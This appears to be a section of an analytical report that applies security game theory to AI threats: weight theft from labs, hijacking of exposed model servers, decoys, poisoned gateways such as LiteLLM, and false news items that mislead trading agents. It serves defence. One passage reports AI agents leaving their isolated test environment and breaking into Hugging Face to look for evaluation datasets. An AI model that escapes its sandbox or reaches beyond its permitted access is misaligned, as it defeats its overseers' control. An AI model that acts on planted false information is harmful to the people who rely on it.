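This record is weak evidence of how often states succeed. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### Three labs and several types of attacker

Most of the games in the earlier sections had one attacker. RAND's levels suggest a game with several attacker types, each with its own capabilities. RAND does not model how attackers choose targets, so the following example is an illustration.

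In a simple example, Labs A, B and C have models whose weights are worth 10, 8 and 5 to a thief, measured as a lead over the best free model. Their security levels are 3, 2 and 1. An attacker succeeds only if its level is higher than the lab's, and it steals the most valuable model it can reach. A level-4 attacker therefore takes Lab A's model, a level-3 attacker takes Lab B's, a level-2 attacker takes Lab C's, and an amateur at level 1 gets nothing.

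The table shows each attacker's gain under different security levels.

| Security of Labs A, B and C | Level-2 attacker | Level-3 attacker | Level-4 attacker | Level-5 attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3, 2, 1 (current) | 5 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| 4, 2, 1 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| 3, 3, 1 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 3, 2, 2 | 0 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

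Raising Lab A to level 4 sends the level-4 attacker to Lab B and cuts its gain only from 10 to 8. Raising Lab B to level 3 leaves the level-3 attacker with Lab C's model and cuts its gain further, from 8 to 5. Raising Lab C to level 2 causes the largest reduction, from 5 to 0, because the level-2 attacker has no other lab it can steal from.

The best upgrade overall depends on how common each type of attacker is. Game theorists call this a Bayesian Stackelberg game, in which the defender knows only the probability of each type. Like the company with three AI services, the defender compares plans by finding the target each type would choose and weighting the losses by how often that type attacks.

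For example, a government might be able to pay for one upgrade and expect ten attacks: six at level 2, three at level 3 and one at level 4. It cares about harm to the public rather than value to the thief. If only Lab A's model can help someone attack a power grid, each theft from Lab A might do harm of 100, compared with 20 for Lab B and 5 for Lab C.

| Upgrade | Thieves' total gain | Harm to the public |
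| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 64 | 190 |
| Lab A to level 4 | 62 | 110 |
| Lab B to level 3 | 55 | 145 |
| Lab C to level 2 | 34 | 160 |

The two columns rank the upgrades in opposite orders. Protecting Lab C takes the most away from thieves, but protecting Lab A prevents the most harm, even though nine of the ten attackers could never have broken into Lab A. Upgrading Lab A prevents 80 units of harm and upgrading Lab B prevents 45, so Lab B is the better buy if the Lab A upgrade costs more than about 1.8 times as much as the Lab B upgrade. It could easily cost more than that, since Lab A would have to move from resisting criminals to resisting states.

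### Partial success, insiders and stolen methods

Real attacks succeed with some probability rather than by a strict rule about levels. A level-4 attacker might have a 50% chance against Lab A, 75% against Lab B and 90% against Lab C. Its expected gains would then be 5, 6 and 4.5. It would choose Lab B even with Lab A still at level 3, so upgrading Lab A would not change its choice.

An attacker with enough people might try all three labs and keep the best model it gets. If the attempts are independent and the chances of success are the same as before, the expected value of that model is about 8.6. Cutting the attacker's chance against Lab A from 50% to 10% reduces this to 7.4, so hardening the leading lab helps only a little against an attacker that tries all three. The models' values do not simply add up, as they could in distillation, because an attacker that already has the best model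 has little use for the others unless they are good at different things.

A thief can also keep trying, and each attempt may cost a state less than defenders assume. RAND warns against judging security by the cost of developing an attack from scratch, because states maintain tools they can use many times.

Unlike outside attackers, insiders usually cannot choose among labs. A disgruntled engineer at Lab A who could copy its weights has no way into Lab B. Stopping that engineer cuts the thief's gain by the full 10, whereas stopping the level-4 attacker cut it by only 2. This makes controls on insiders especially worthwhile. The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. The advantage is smaller against an intelligence service that recruits insiders, since it can look for one at whichever lab is easiest.

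People with limited access can also exceed it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in 2026 to use Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. They did not take any weights.

A thief may also switch to another target within the same lab. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a lab might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its methods only at level 2 if it thinks the weights are in greater danger. But if Lab A did this and its methods were worth 9 to a state with plenty of chips, the level-4 attacker would take the methods, and its gain would fall from 10 to 9 rather than to 8. The same methods might be worth very little, except to sell, to a criminal group that could not train a large model.

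### Protecting the leader or setting a common minimum

The case for concentrating protection on the leading model depends partly on how far the other labs are ahead of open-weight models. If open-weight models improve enough to take 5 off every value in the example, the three labs' weights are worth 5, 3 and 0, and nobody has a reason to steal from Lab C. If the reduction is 8, the values are 2, 0 and 0, and raising Lab A to level 4 leaves a level-4 attacker with nothing worth stealing. The same is true of a state that already has a model as good as Lab B's. Concentrating protection also makes sense when only the leading model could do great harm.

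The case for a common security minimum is stronger when several labs are close together and well ahead of the free models. Raising Lab A to level 4 cuts the level-4 attacker's gain by 2, raising Lab B as well cuts it by another 3, and raising Lab C removes the last 5. Most of the benefit comes only when the other labs follow. Lab A has good reason to protect its own model but cannot control Lab B, so the minimum would have to come from a government or an agreement among the labs.

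A minimum security level also works better when a different lab takes the lead. Arnold (2025) argues in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while models advance in months. By the time Lab A has finished its level-4 facility, Lab B may have a model worth 12, which a level-3 attacker could steal because Lab B is still at level 2.

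In the example, a minimum of level 3 would stop nine of the ten attacks and reduce the harm from 190 to 100. The level-4 attacker would cause all the remaining harm. Stopping that attacker would require level 4 at every lab. Rosen says that stronger protections of this kind would mean isolating systems from outside networks and limiting employees' access, which could slow the development of new models. Level 5 is even more restrictive. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a level-5 facility for running models, with limited connectivity and fixed software.

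There is also a strategic argument against making every lab secure against states, but it seems weak. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) discusses a world in which countries restrain one another's AI projects by threatening sabotage. This would require security good enough to keep out other thieves but not rival governments. Barnett and Scher doubt that such a world would be stable.

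The most defensible starting point seems to be requiring level 3 security for every lab with a real lead over the free models, and more for any model that could do exceptional harm. The requirement could end when a lab loses its lead. For example, once anyone can download a model as good as Lab C's, a thief has no reason to steal Lab C's weights.

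## Exposed AI servers and stolen access

A thief can use a model without stealing its weights by sending requests through someone else's server or cloud account, leaving the owner to pay. Security researchers call this LLMjacking, after large language models (LLMs). Only a few labs have weights worth stealing, but anyone who hosts a model or pays for access can be a victim. In early 2026 the security companies SentinelLabs and Censys found 175,000 publicly reachable servers in 130 countries running Ollama, a program for hosting models on one's own machines, according to Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026).

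With that many targets, many attackers don't choose between them at all. They try everything and keep whatever works.

### What the attackers gain

The security company Symantec studied these attackers with a decoy that imitated an unprotected AI service. By 21 October 2026, when Symantec published its findings, the decoy had logged more than 127,000 outside requests. One operator sent it the full instructions for an agent that would have used the hijacked model to plan attacks. The agent was meant to find new victims, steal their data and install cryptocurrency miners, taking up to 100,000 steps without human approval.

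Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* lists systems that hijackers look for, including self-hosted model servers, hastily built test systems, servers that connect a model to tools, and gateways to a company's paid accounts. The hijackers get free computing and stay anonymous, and no provider can ban them for abuse. Sysdig points out that self-hosted servers are also attractive because they have no usage quota and produce no invoice.

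Stolen access to paid models costs victims more. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled several cases in 2026 at financial, retail, technology and transport companies. Charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day at some of them and reached $1 million in total, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* (2026). Most of the attackers got in with stolen cloud credentials. In several cases, they turned on AI services that were switched off. A company that listed only the AI systems it was using would therefore miss some of the systems attackers could target.

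Small customers are targets too. Tom's Hardware describes a thief who ran up $82,314 on an account that normally cost about $180 a month. The thief cares about how much can be charged to the account, which may have little to do with how much its owner usually spends.

The thief earns much less than the victim loses. Jet Night, a service that resells access, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use. One of its suppliers cost a victim nearly $1 million in under eight hours. With a hypothetical 1,000 subscribers, Jet Night would take in $60,000 a month, about 6% of that victim's loss.

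Quick detection reduces both the company's loss and the thief's earnings. Suppose a thief uses $100,000 worth of access a day and resells it at a 95% discount. If the company notices after ten days, it loses $1 million and the thief earns $50,000. If it notices after an hour, it loses about $4,200 and the thief earns about $210, which may not cover the cost of getting in. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, quicker detection would be a higher repair rate.

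Some attackers may aim to run up a victim's charges. The security company CrowdStrike calls doing this deliberately "cost harvesting", according to Shivam in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*. If this is the attacker's goal, the game is close to zero-sum. But a large bill is poor evidence of this motive, because an attacker who resells stolen access to many users would also produce one.

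### Attackers who scan and attackers who choose

A mass attacker uses almost no resources on each target. In one campaign, somebody repeatedly asked AI servers how many states the US has, to find out which ones would answer. Didier Stevens of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, wrote that the aim was "not necessarily to exploit them, but to use them," according to IT Brew's *Cyberattackers taking inventory of exposed LLMs* (2026). Another group found exposed servers, checked that they worked and resold access at 40–60% below the normal price. According to Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*, attackers began trying to use a server within hours of it appearing in public scan results.

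A targeted attacker wants something that only certain victims have, so an unprotected server elsewhere is no substitute. eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* reports that Google suspects a China-linked espionage group of running an open-weight model inside cloud systems it had already broken into. The group has targeted academic, medical and military research organisations in North America and kept access to some of their networks for over a year. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* reports that spies also look for companies' own models, training data and prompts.

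The two kinds of attacker respond differently to protection. A mass attacker with no limit on how many servers it can use attacks every profitable one, so securing one doesn't make the others more likely to be attacked. But a reseller that needs a certain amount of access for its customers will replace whatever it loses. Some sellers promise free replacement credentials if a provider blocks the old ones, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026). Attacks are then likely to shift to other victims, but across so many that no single one would notice the difference. Requiring a password is worthwhile for the owner of an exposed server in either case.

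### Why many weak targets escape

Most internet users neglect some precaution, yet most come to no harm in a given year. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley try to explain this in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). They argue that someone who attacks a whole population has to pay for every attempt, including those that yield nothing, so a real weakness can still not be worth exploiting on a large scale. Knowing a dog's name may occasionally let an attacker into its owner's bank account, but finding out the names of a million dogs would cost far more than the accounts are worth. Security advice often assumes instead that an attacker will find and exploit a person's weakest point.

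Herley examined the attacker's side of this in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010). Sending a million scam emails costs little more than sending a thousand. An attacker who puts effort into each victim reaches far fewer people, so must find victims worth much more than average. This works only if a few people hold most of the value and the attacker can tell who they are, and it leaves everyone else safe from that attacker even if they are careless.

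Suppose 100,000 companies have exposed servers, some of which lead to records worth $5,000 to a thief. Searching a server by hand costs $200. The thief can also run a quick $5 check on each server, which flags 80% of the valuable servers and 5% of the others, and then search only the flagged servers by hand. Or the thief can have a language model search every server for $20 each.

| Method | Valuable servers | Cost | Proceeds | Profit |
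| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search all by hand | 1,000 | $20 million | $5 million | −$15 million |
| Quick check, then search by hand | 1,000 | $1.65 million | $4 million | $2.35 million |
| Quick check, then search by hand | 100 | $1.52 million | $0.4 million | −$1.12 million |
| Language model searches all | 1,000 | $2 million | $5 million | $3 million |
| Language model searches all | 100 | $2 million | $0.5 million | −$1.5 million |

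If 1,000 servers are valuable, their owners are safe from a thief who can't tell them apart from the rest, but not from one who can use the quick check to find them. If only 100 are valuable, the thief loses money even with the quick check, because most of the effort goes to false leads. In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012), Herley uses this problem to explain why scammers tell implausible stories. Such a story puts off sceptical people at the start, so the scammer spends time only on those likely to pay.

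This argument doesn't apply to the model on an exposed server, because an attacker can check whether the model works by asking it one question, which takes almost no effort. It applies to whatever else the attacker can reach through the server, as long as someone has to look through it.

### When tailoring an attack becomes cheap

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that language models will remove much of this protection. Until now, they say, attackers could go wide or deep but not both. They use a simple formula for the value of an attack:

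value = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding and exploiting the flaw

Finding a flaw in a program with a thousand users is seldom worth a human expert's time. Criminals tend to treat all victims alike, for example by locking everyone's files, because working out what each person would pay most to protect takes too long. A language model could reduce the expert time needed to find such flaws and increase the profit from each victim.

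Carlini and colleagues tested several parts of such attacks, mostly on public data, including half a million emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron.

| Task | Result | Cost of running the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find passwords in the Enron emails | Over 600; a conventional tool found just over 300 | $60–100; the conventional tool cost $1.50 |
| Find material for blackmail in the Enron emails | One employee's extramarital affair | Several thousand dollars |
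| Find private financial documents among a million web images | 12 images | About $10,000 |
| Find flaws in 200 browser extensions with under 1,000 users each | 19 real flaws, 3 of them serious | $270 |

They also gave a model control of five web servers they had set up with different software. Given the same instructions each time, it changed all five to record users' passwords, though it failed to restart one. A conventional program would have needed separate code for each server.

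These demonstrations show that the models could do the work, but not that anyone could make money from it. The financial documents cost over $800 each to find. Each serious flaw in the extensions cost $90 to find, excluding human labour. The model reported 54 flaws, and Carlini and colleagues had to check them by hand because it couldn't yet build working attacks to test them. They judged these attacks were still too expensive. Flaws of this type earned researchers an average reward of $501 from companies with millions of users, and a flaw that affects a few hundred people would be worth much less to a criminal.

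Most of the experiments also skipped the hard part by assuming that the attacker already controlled the victim's computer, and none of them measured whether victims would pay. Enron's staff wrote their emails over twenty years ago, when people were more likely to share passwords in them.

Carlini and colleagues expected the attacks to become profitable as prices fell, and models have since become cheaper and more capable. In September 2026 Google reported that a team of AI agents had compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). The attack was broad, but stealing credentials doesn't require much tailoring.

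LLMjacking strengthens their argument because it lowers the cost that held these schemes back. LB.ua reports that criminals sell access to leading models at discounts of up to 97%. At that discount, searching a server in the example would cost $0.60 instead of $20. Searching all 100,000 would cost $60,000, and the thief would make $440,000 even if only 100 of them held anything valuable. Breaking in and selling the records would add to the cost, so the real profit would be lower. But companies that were safe because nobody would bother to search their files may not stay safe for much longer.

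### Attackers who do not always pick the best target

The games so far assume that an attacker always chooses the target with the highest return. Real attackers make mistakes, have incomplete information and follow habits. A quantal response model allows for this by having attackers choose better targets more often without always choosing the best one. If target *i* has a return of *U*ᵢ, its share of the attacks is

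e^(λ*U*ᵢ) / (e^(λ*U*₁) + e^(λ*U*₂) + … + e^(λ*U*ₙ))

The number λ is the attacker's precision. For three targets with returns of 3, 2 and 1, the shares are:

| Precision | Return of 3 | Return of 2 | Return of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

At a precision of 0 the attacker ignores the returns, and as precision rises the model approaches perfect rationality.

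This matters most for targets that a security game leaves unprotected. The company with a coding agent, a medical assistant and a customer-service bot gave the medical assistant no coverage, because an attacker could expect 3.08 from either of the others and only 2 from the medical assistant. An attacker with a precision of 1 would still direct 15% of its attacks at the medical assistant. Each of those attacks would cause the company a loss of 10, so its expected loss would be 2.90 instead of the 1.54 that the game predicted, and half of it would come from the medical assistant. The hedged plan, which gave the medical assistant coverage of 0.27, would reduce the expected loss to 2.35. A company can therefore have good reason to protect the medical assistant even if it has estimated the attacker's values correctly.

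Laboratory experiments support a version of this model. In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (2013), Nguyen, Yang and colleagues had 547 people play the attacker in a total of 11,102 games. In their model, people weigh the chance of being caught, the reward and the penalty separately instead of combining them into an expected return. Defences built on this model did better than defences designed for a perfectly rational attacker, even against security experts, who played more rationally than paid online participants.

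In earlier experiments, ordinary quantal response had performed worse than MATCH, a method that limits the damage from an attacker's mistakes without trying to predict them. The separate weights put quantal response ahead again.

There is less field evidence. PROTECT, the Coast Guard's patrol system, assumes a quantal-response attacker, but ports have had too few attacks to test the assumption. Poaching is common enough to provide a test. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching*, Kar, Ford and colleagues (2017) compared 41 models using records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. A group of decision trees, which sort places by a series of yes-or-no questions, predicted poaching better than models similar to quantal response.

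The formula also has a flaw that matters when there are thousands of similar servers. Suppose the target with a return of 1 is one of ten identical servers. At a precision of 1, the ten together would receive half of all attacks, and the best target's share would fall from 67% to 37%. That might be right for a careless scanner that tries addresses at random, but it makes no sense for a spy who wants one company's data and would ignore the nine extra servers.

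### Estimating precision from decoy logs

A defender could try to measure precision by setting up several decoys that appear to offer different returns and counting the attacks on each. It would then find the value of λ that best fits the counts, though deciding what to count is difficult.

Suppose attackers with a precision of 1 make 1,000 attacks on three decoys with returns of 3, 2 and 1. The decoys receive about 665, 245 and 90 attacks. Automated scanners also probe each decoy 1,000 times, regardless of its apparent value. If the defender counts the scans as attacks, the totals are 1,665, 1,245 and 1,090, and the estimated precision is only about 0.2. The attackers would look almost indifferent to value when they are fairly selective, and the defender would spread its protection too thinly.

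Real logs contain a lot of this noise. Most of the requests to Symantec's decoy were searches for models, attempts to use stolen keys and probes for exposed configuration files. Two internet addresses sent tens of thousands of probes to another set of decoys, run by the security company GreyNoise, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies*. The opposite mistake is also possible, since one attacker can use many addresses. Symantec counted tens of thousands of addresses but did not say how many attackers were behind them, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*.

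Zenity Labs found some serious abuse among the probes. Between March and May 2026, it caught three operators using its decoys to run hacking tools or other software. Three operators are too few to estimate how attackers choose targets.

Decoy servers also miss attackers who don't scan the internet for targets. Most of Mandiant's cases began with stolen credentials, and a decoy server would have recorded none of them. Planting fake credentials where a thief might look would be a better way to study these attackers. A spy already inside a hospital's network also has no reason to visit an unknown server on the public internet.

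Attackers can also learn to recognise decoys. Models answer the question about the number of states differently, which helps to tell them apart, and a similar test might expose a decoy whose answers match no known model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* reports that Symantec's decoy recorded the attackers' instructions without running their tools. An operator who waited for results could therefore have become suspicious. If careful attackers leave early, most of the activity in the log will come from careless ones.

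### Placing decoys inside a network

Decoys can also help to catch attackers. Park and Dagher (2025), in *Adaptive Honeypot Allocation in Multi-Attacker Networks via Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, consider where a defender should put a few of them when several attackers are moving through its network. The model is for computer networks in general. Each attacker has a target and a set of hacking techniques, and the defender is unsure of both. It proceeds in rounds:

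1. The defender gives each type of attacker a probability, starting with equal ones.
2. It values each machine by how close it is to the targets. A target's value shrinks by a factor α for every step away from it. With α = 0.4, a machine one step from a target worth 15 and two steps from one worth 20 is worth 0.4 × 15 + 0.16 × 20 = 9.2.
3. It chooses where to put the decoys, possibly at random, taking into account the route that each type would prefer.
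4. It watches which routes and techniques the attackers use, updates the probabilities, and moves the decoys for the next round.

Park and Dagher simulated seven pairs of attackers on a network of 15 machines. The most skilled attackers reached their targets in the first round and sometimes in the second, but no attacker succeeded after that. On networks of 100 machines, their method generally protected the defender better than placing decoys at random or on the most valuable machines. With only one decoy, it sometimes did worse than both alternatives because the defender knew nothing about the attackers in the first round.

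Those first rounds matter more than they appear to in the simulations, since an attacker who copies a database once may not need to return. The results also depend on what the defender assumes about value. When α was 0.3 or less, machines away from the targets seemed worth so little that the defender placed no decoys.

The simulated attackers are also unusually predictable. They know the layout of the network, always take the easiest route, and never learn to recognise a decoy. If an attacker instead chose among three routes with returns of 3, 2 and 1 at a precision of 1, a decoy on the best route would catch it only 67% of the time. If the attacker also recognised half of all decoys, that would drop to 33%.

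Updating the probabilities could still help a company tell a targeted attacker from mass attackers, who only want free computing. Suppose that 5% of intruders are targeted attackers, and that the company plants a fake folder of research plans. A targeted attacker opens it 60% of the time and a mass attacker 2% of the time. If an intruder opens the folder, the probability that they are a targeted attacker rises from 5% to 61%. The company should then check what else the intruder has looked at before shutting off the stolen access, unless the charges or the risk to its data are growing too fast to wait.

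## AI agents that share a feed or a gateway

An attacker who wants to reach thousands of AI systems doesn't always have to find them one by one, as the thieves who scan for exposed servers do. Many systems depend on the same data feed, software library, gateway or model, and corrupting this shared component can affect all of them at once. The basic security game leaves this out, but a simple correction is to count the component as a target too, with an attractiveness of

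probability of success × total value of the systems it reaches − cost of the attack

For example, 200 trading agents might read the same news feed. Each is worth 1 to an attacker, and attacking the feed costs 20. A bank has an agent worth 30 that uses only the bank's own data. Attacking any single agent costs 5, and every attack succeeds with probability 0.5.

| Target | Value reached | Cost | Attacker's return |
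| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feed with 200 agents | 200 | 20 | 80 |
| The bank's agent | 30 | 5 | 10 |
| One of the 200 agents | 1 | 5 | −4.5 |
| One of four feeds with 50 agents each | 50 | 20 | 5 |

The feed is eight times as attractive as the bank's agent, even though none of the agents that read it would be worth attacking alone. An owner of one of these agents who considered only that agent's value would wrongly conclude that it was safe.

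Splitting the 200 agents across four independent feeds cuts the attacker's return on each feed to 5. The bank's agent then becomes the best target, so the split leaves the bank worse off even though it never used the shared feed. With three feeds, the return on each would be about 13, still too high for the bank's agent to become the best target. With five, the return on each would be zero.

### One false news item and many trading agents

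Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, tested how easily false news can mislead a trading agent, a language model that reads a stock's price data and recent news, then decides whether to buy, sell or hold. The attacker can only post text in public, where the agent's feed may pick it up. The study covered about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and fast OpenAI model, made most of the decisions. An attack succeeded if it changed the agent's action or the number of shares. In 150 runs without a false item, the decision never changed.

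False information changed the agent's decision 62% of the time, compared with 14% for text that tried to give it new instructions. An attacker has to choose a stock as well as a feed, because the stock mattered more than the method of deception. Average success rates ranged from 34% for Microsoft shares to 87% for Amazon, but only from 51% to 79% across the five methods. The difference between stocks depended partly on what the agent would have done without the attack, since attacks worked 68% of the time on stocks it was going to leave alone and 48% on stocks it was about to buy.

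To measure the financial effect, Wang and Saxena gave the agent $10,000 in cash and $10,000 of credit, and replayed two months of prices for six stocks. Each false item of good news led the agent to place orders worth $16,000–17,000, but the money at stake in a single false item averaged only $30 for good news and $125 for bad. They estimate that someone who traded ahead of the agent's orders could make about $10 per agent. The attacker in their paper couldn't do this because it has no capital or brokerage account.

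The agent's value in the formula is what an attacker earns from it, not the $16,000 size of the orders. At $10 per agent and a success probability of 0.5, a feed with 200 agents would bring in $1,000. An attacker who spent $20,000 on the operation would need 4,000 agents to break even.

The $10 is also uncertain. It assumes thinly traded stocks, and the six in the test trade more heavily, so the profit on them would probably be lower. But thousands of agents placing the same order within seconds would move the price further than the estimate allows, and attacking the feed would then earn more than attacking the same agents separately. Wang and Saxena simulated one account at a time, so they could not measure this effect, and they do not say how many agents would make the attack worthwhile.

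A false report from one trusted source can move the stock market. In 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. Within three minutes, the S&P 500 had lost an estimated $136 billion in value.

An attacker who wanted to hurt the agents' owners would have less control than these figures suggest. When Wang and Saxena kept up the false good news for the whole two months, the accounts ended up $1,309 better off on average than without the attack, mostly because of one stock. False bad news left them $309 worse off.

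### Gateways and open-source software

A gateway is software through which a company's applications send requests to AI models from several providers. It holds the keys to the company's accounts with those providers, so an attacker who breaks into it gets something to sell, whatever the applications do. Microsoft's *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (2026) describes break-ins at a gateway and at two other kinds of AI software that hold keys or passwords:

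| Software | What it does | What the attackers wanted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LiteLLM | Connects applications to AI providers | Provider keys, the gateway's database, and computing power to mine cryptocurrency |
| RAGFlow | Finds documents for a model to use | Provider keys as users entered them |
| Kestra | Runs automated workflows | Passwords and keys from neighbouring systems, and computing power for mining |

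Microsoft advises companies to protect gateways as they would their most sensitive password stores. The mining shows that a shared component can have its own value to an attacker, on top of the value of the systems behind it. The motives are clear, but three cases that Microsoft selected can't show how often attackers prefer gateways to other targets.

Other attackers have corrupted LiteLLM itself, so everyone who installed the new version also installed malicious code. The security company Socket estimates that LiteLLM is downloaded about 23 million times a week, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Researchers linked an archive of files stolen in a March attack to 2,488 corporate domains, including Samsung's and Cisco's. In October, attackers published another malicious version, which stayed on Python's main download site for less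 than two hours.

The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) reports about 49,000 downloads of the poisoned version. The number of victims may be much smaller, because automated systems often download the same software repeatedly. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon cloud credentials could reach. According to LiteLLM's analysis, the attack began with a key that somebody had published by mistake in May. The team noticed but never cancelled the key.

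That is a very low cost for an attack that reaches so many organisations. If each of the 2,488 organisations' credentials were worth $100 to a thief, an attack with a 50% chance of success would bring in about $124,000 on average. A thief who could use only 100 sets before their owners changed them would expect $5,000 at the same odds. The formula adds up the value of every system, so it can overstate what a thief gains from stolen credentials, although it may understate what a manipulator gains from a news feed.

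An attacker's reach can also extend through several components. HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), one responder's account of the March attack, traces it to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used. The attackers corrupted Trivy and stole the credential that let them publish LiteLLM releases. Trivy's value to them therefore included access to everything LiteLLM could reach.

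Attackers have also targeted other services that hold many developers' assets. Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source* describes three cases from 2026. At OpenCode, an open-source coding assistant, hackers stole keys that developers had saved for OpenAI and Anthropic models, and several developers had to pay for requests they hadn't made. At Fireworks, which trains and runs open models for its customers, hackers viewed billing details and some customers' datasets and unfinished model weights. At Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, the intruders were OpenAI's AI agents. They had left their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and were looking for evaluation datasets.

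According to the security company Wiz, at least nine AI development platforms reported break-ins in October. InternetUA's *Три атаки на платформи ШІ* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, notes that the attack on Fireworks may have had nothing to do with openness. A better explanation for all three attacks is that the platforms hold a lot of valuable information in one place. Mateo Rojas-Carulla of the security company Check Point makes the same point in Cybernews' *Hackers could steal OpenAI, Anthropic keys through LiteLLM bugs*, predicting that attackers will choose the layer that offers "the greatest access with the least resistance".

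### Why users protect a shared component too little

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) explains why people who share a risk may not protect themselves against it. Its main example is two airlines deciding whether to screen baggage. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from the other airline.

The same reasoning applies to two companies that share a gateway. Using the airline figures, a company without protection has a 20% chance of letting an attacker in through its own account, and a 10% chance of letting one in who harms the other company. A successful attack costs the victim 1,000, and protection costs 185. Each company then faces these expected costs:

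| | The other company protects its account | The other company does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It protects its own account | 185 | 285 |
| It does not | 200 | 280 |

A company saves money by protecting its account if the other company protects its own. If the other company doesn't, protection costs 5 more than it saves, because the company may suffer the loss anyway. The two stable outcomes are that both companies protect their accounts and pay 185 each, or that neither does and each expects to lose 280. A company would protect its account regardless of what the other did only if protection cost less than 180.

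When one careless user can expose everyone, each user has less reason to protect themselves. Cybernews reports that Check Point found a flaw in LiteLLM, since fixed, that let a user with the lowest level of access take over the gateway. Suppose that each unprotected user has a 20% chance of letting an attacker in, and that any break-in costs every user 1,000. Protection is worth 200 to a user if everyone else is protected, 160 if one other user is unprotected, about 21 if ten are, and about 2 if twenty are. Kunreuther and Heal likewise find that, on a computer network, the incentive to protect one's own machine approaches zero as the number of users grows.

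Their model takes the probability of an attack as given, but a real attacker would look for the least protected user. Protecting one account therefore doesn't help if another is weaker. A lab that makes its model harder to distill may at least divert the attacker to a rival, but the users of a shared gateway all suffer whichever account the attacker uses.

### Who should pay

The operator of a shared component can usually protect it at the lowest cost, because the operator has to do the work only once. If a successful attack on the feed has a probability of 0.5 and would cost each of the 200 agents' owners 1, the expected loss is 0.5 per owner and 100 in total. Suppose the operator could prevent the attack by spending 30 on checking its sources. No owner would pay 30 to save 0.5, but the operator could recover the cost by charging each owner 0.15.

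This is harder for free software because most users pay nothing. Help Net Security reports that the October attack did not affect LiteLLM's enterprise customers who downloaded the software from its private registry, but this safer source did not protect anyone else.

Many companies also use LiteLLM inside other products without knowing it, so they can't be expected to help pay for protecting it. The companies that sell those products have the strongest obligation to contribute, because they chose the component, know it is there and make money from it. A few large users might also find it worthwhile to pay for everyone. For example, an owner with 60 of the 200 agents would expect to lose 30 without the protection, which is as much as it costs.

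A small payment to one user is sometimes enough to get others to protect their accounts too. In the example with two companies, a subsidy of just over 5 brings one company's cost below 180, so it protects its account whatever the other does. The other company then does the same without a subsidy, and their combined cost falls from 560 to 370. Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, work out when a change by some users leads the rest to follow if the users differ. Wharton Magazine's *At Risk* describes their preferred remedy as a mix of regulation, insurance and third-party inspections. An insurer could offer a discount of more than 5 to any company that passed an inspection.

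Tipping would be harder on the gateway where one careless user exposes everyone. At a price of 185, a user would buy protection only if all the others already had, so a subsidy would have to cover all but one user. Requiring strong logins from every user would be simpler for the operator.

Users can also limit the damage a component can do to them, which helps even if nobody else does it. Microsoft recommends giving each team its own key with a spending limit. An owner could cap how much a trading agent buys or sells in response to one unconfirmed report. If every owner halved their agent's value to the attacker in this way, the return from attacking the feed would fall from 80 to 30.

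### Diversity and its costs

Splitting the agents over four feeds protected them in the example because each feed still cost 20 to attack. If the four operators had to share the original feed's security budget and each feed cost only 5 to attack, the attacker would earn 20 from attacking one and would again prefer a feed to the bank's agent. An attacker who could attack all four would earn 80, as much as before the split. Clubic reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, told TechCrunch that not every platform can afford the monitoring it needs, so this is a realistic worry.

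Even if each feed still costs 20 to attack, an attacker with enough resources can earn 20 by attacking all four. On average, the attacker still reaches 100 agents. The chance of corrupting at least one feed rises from 50% to 94%, but the chance of reaching all 200 agents falls from 50% to 6%. This tradeoff is worthwhile for a stock market, where the main danger is that everyone sells at once.

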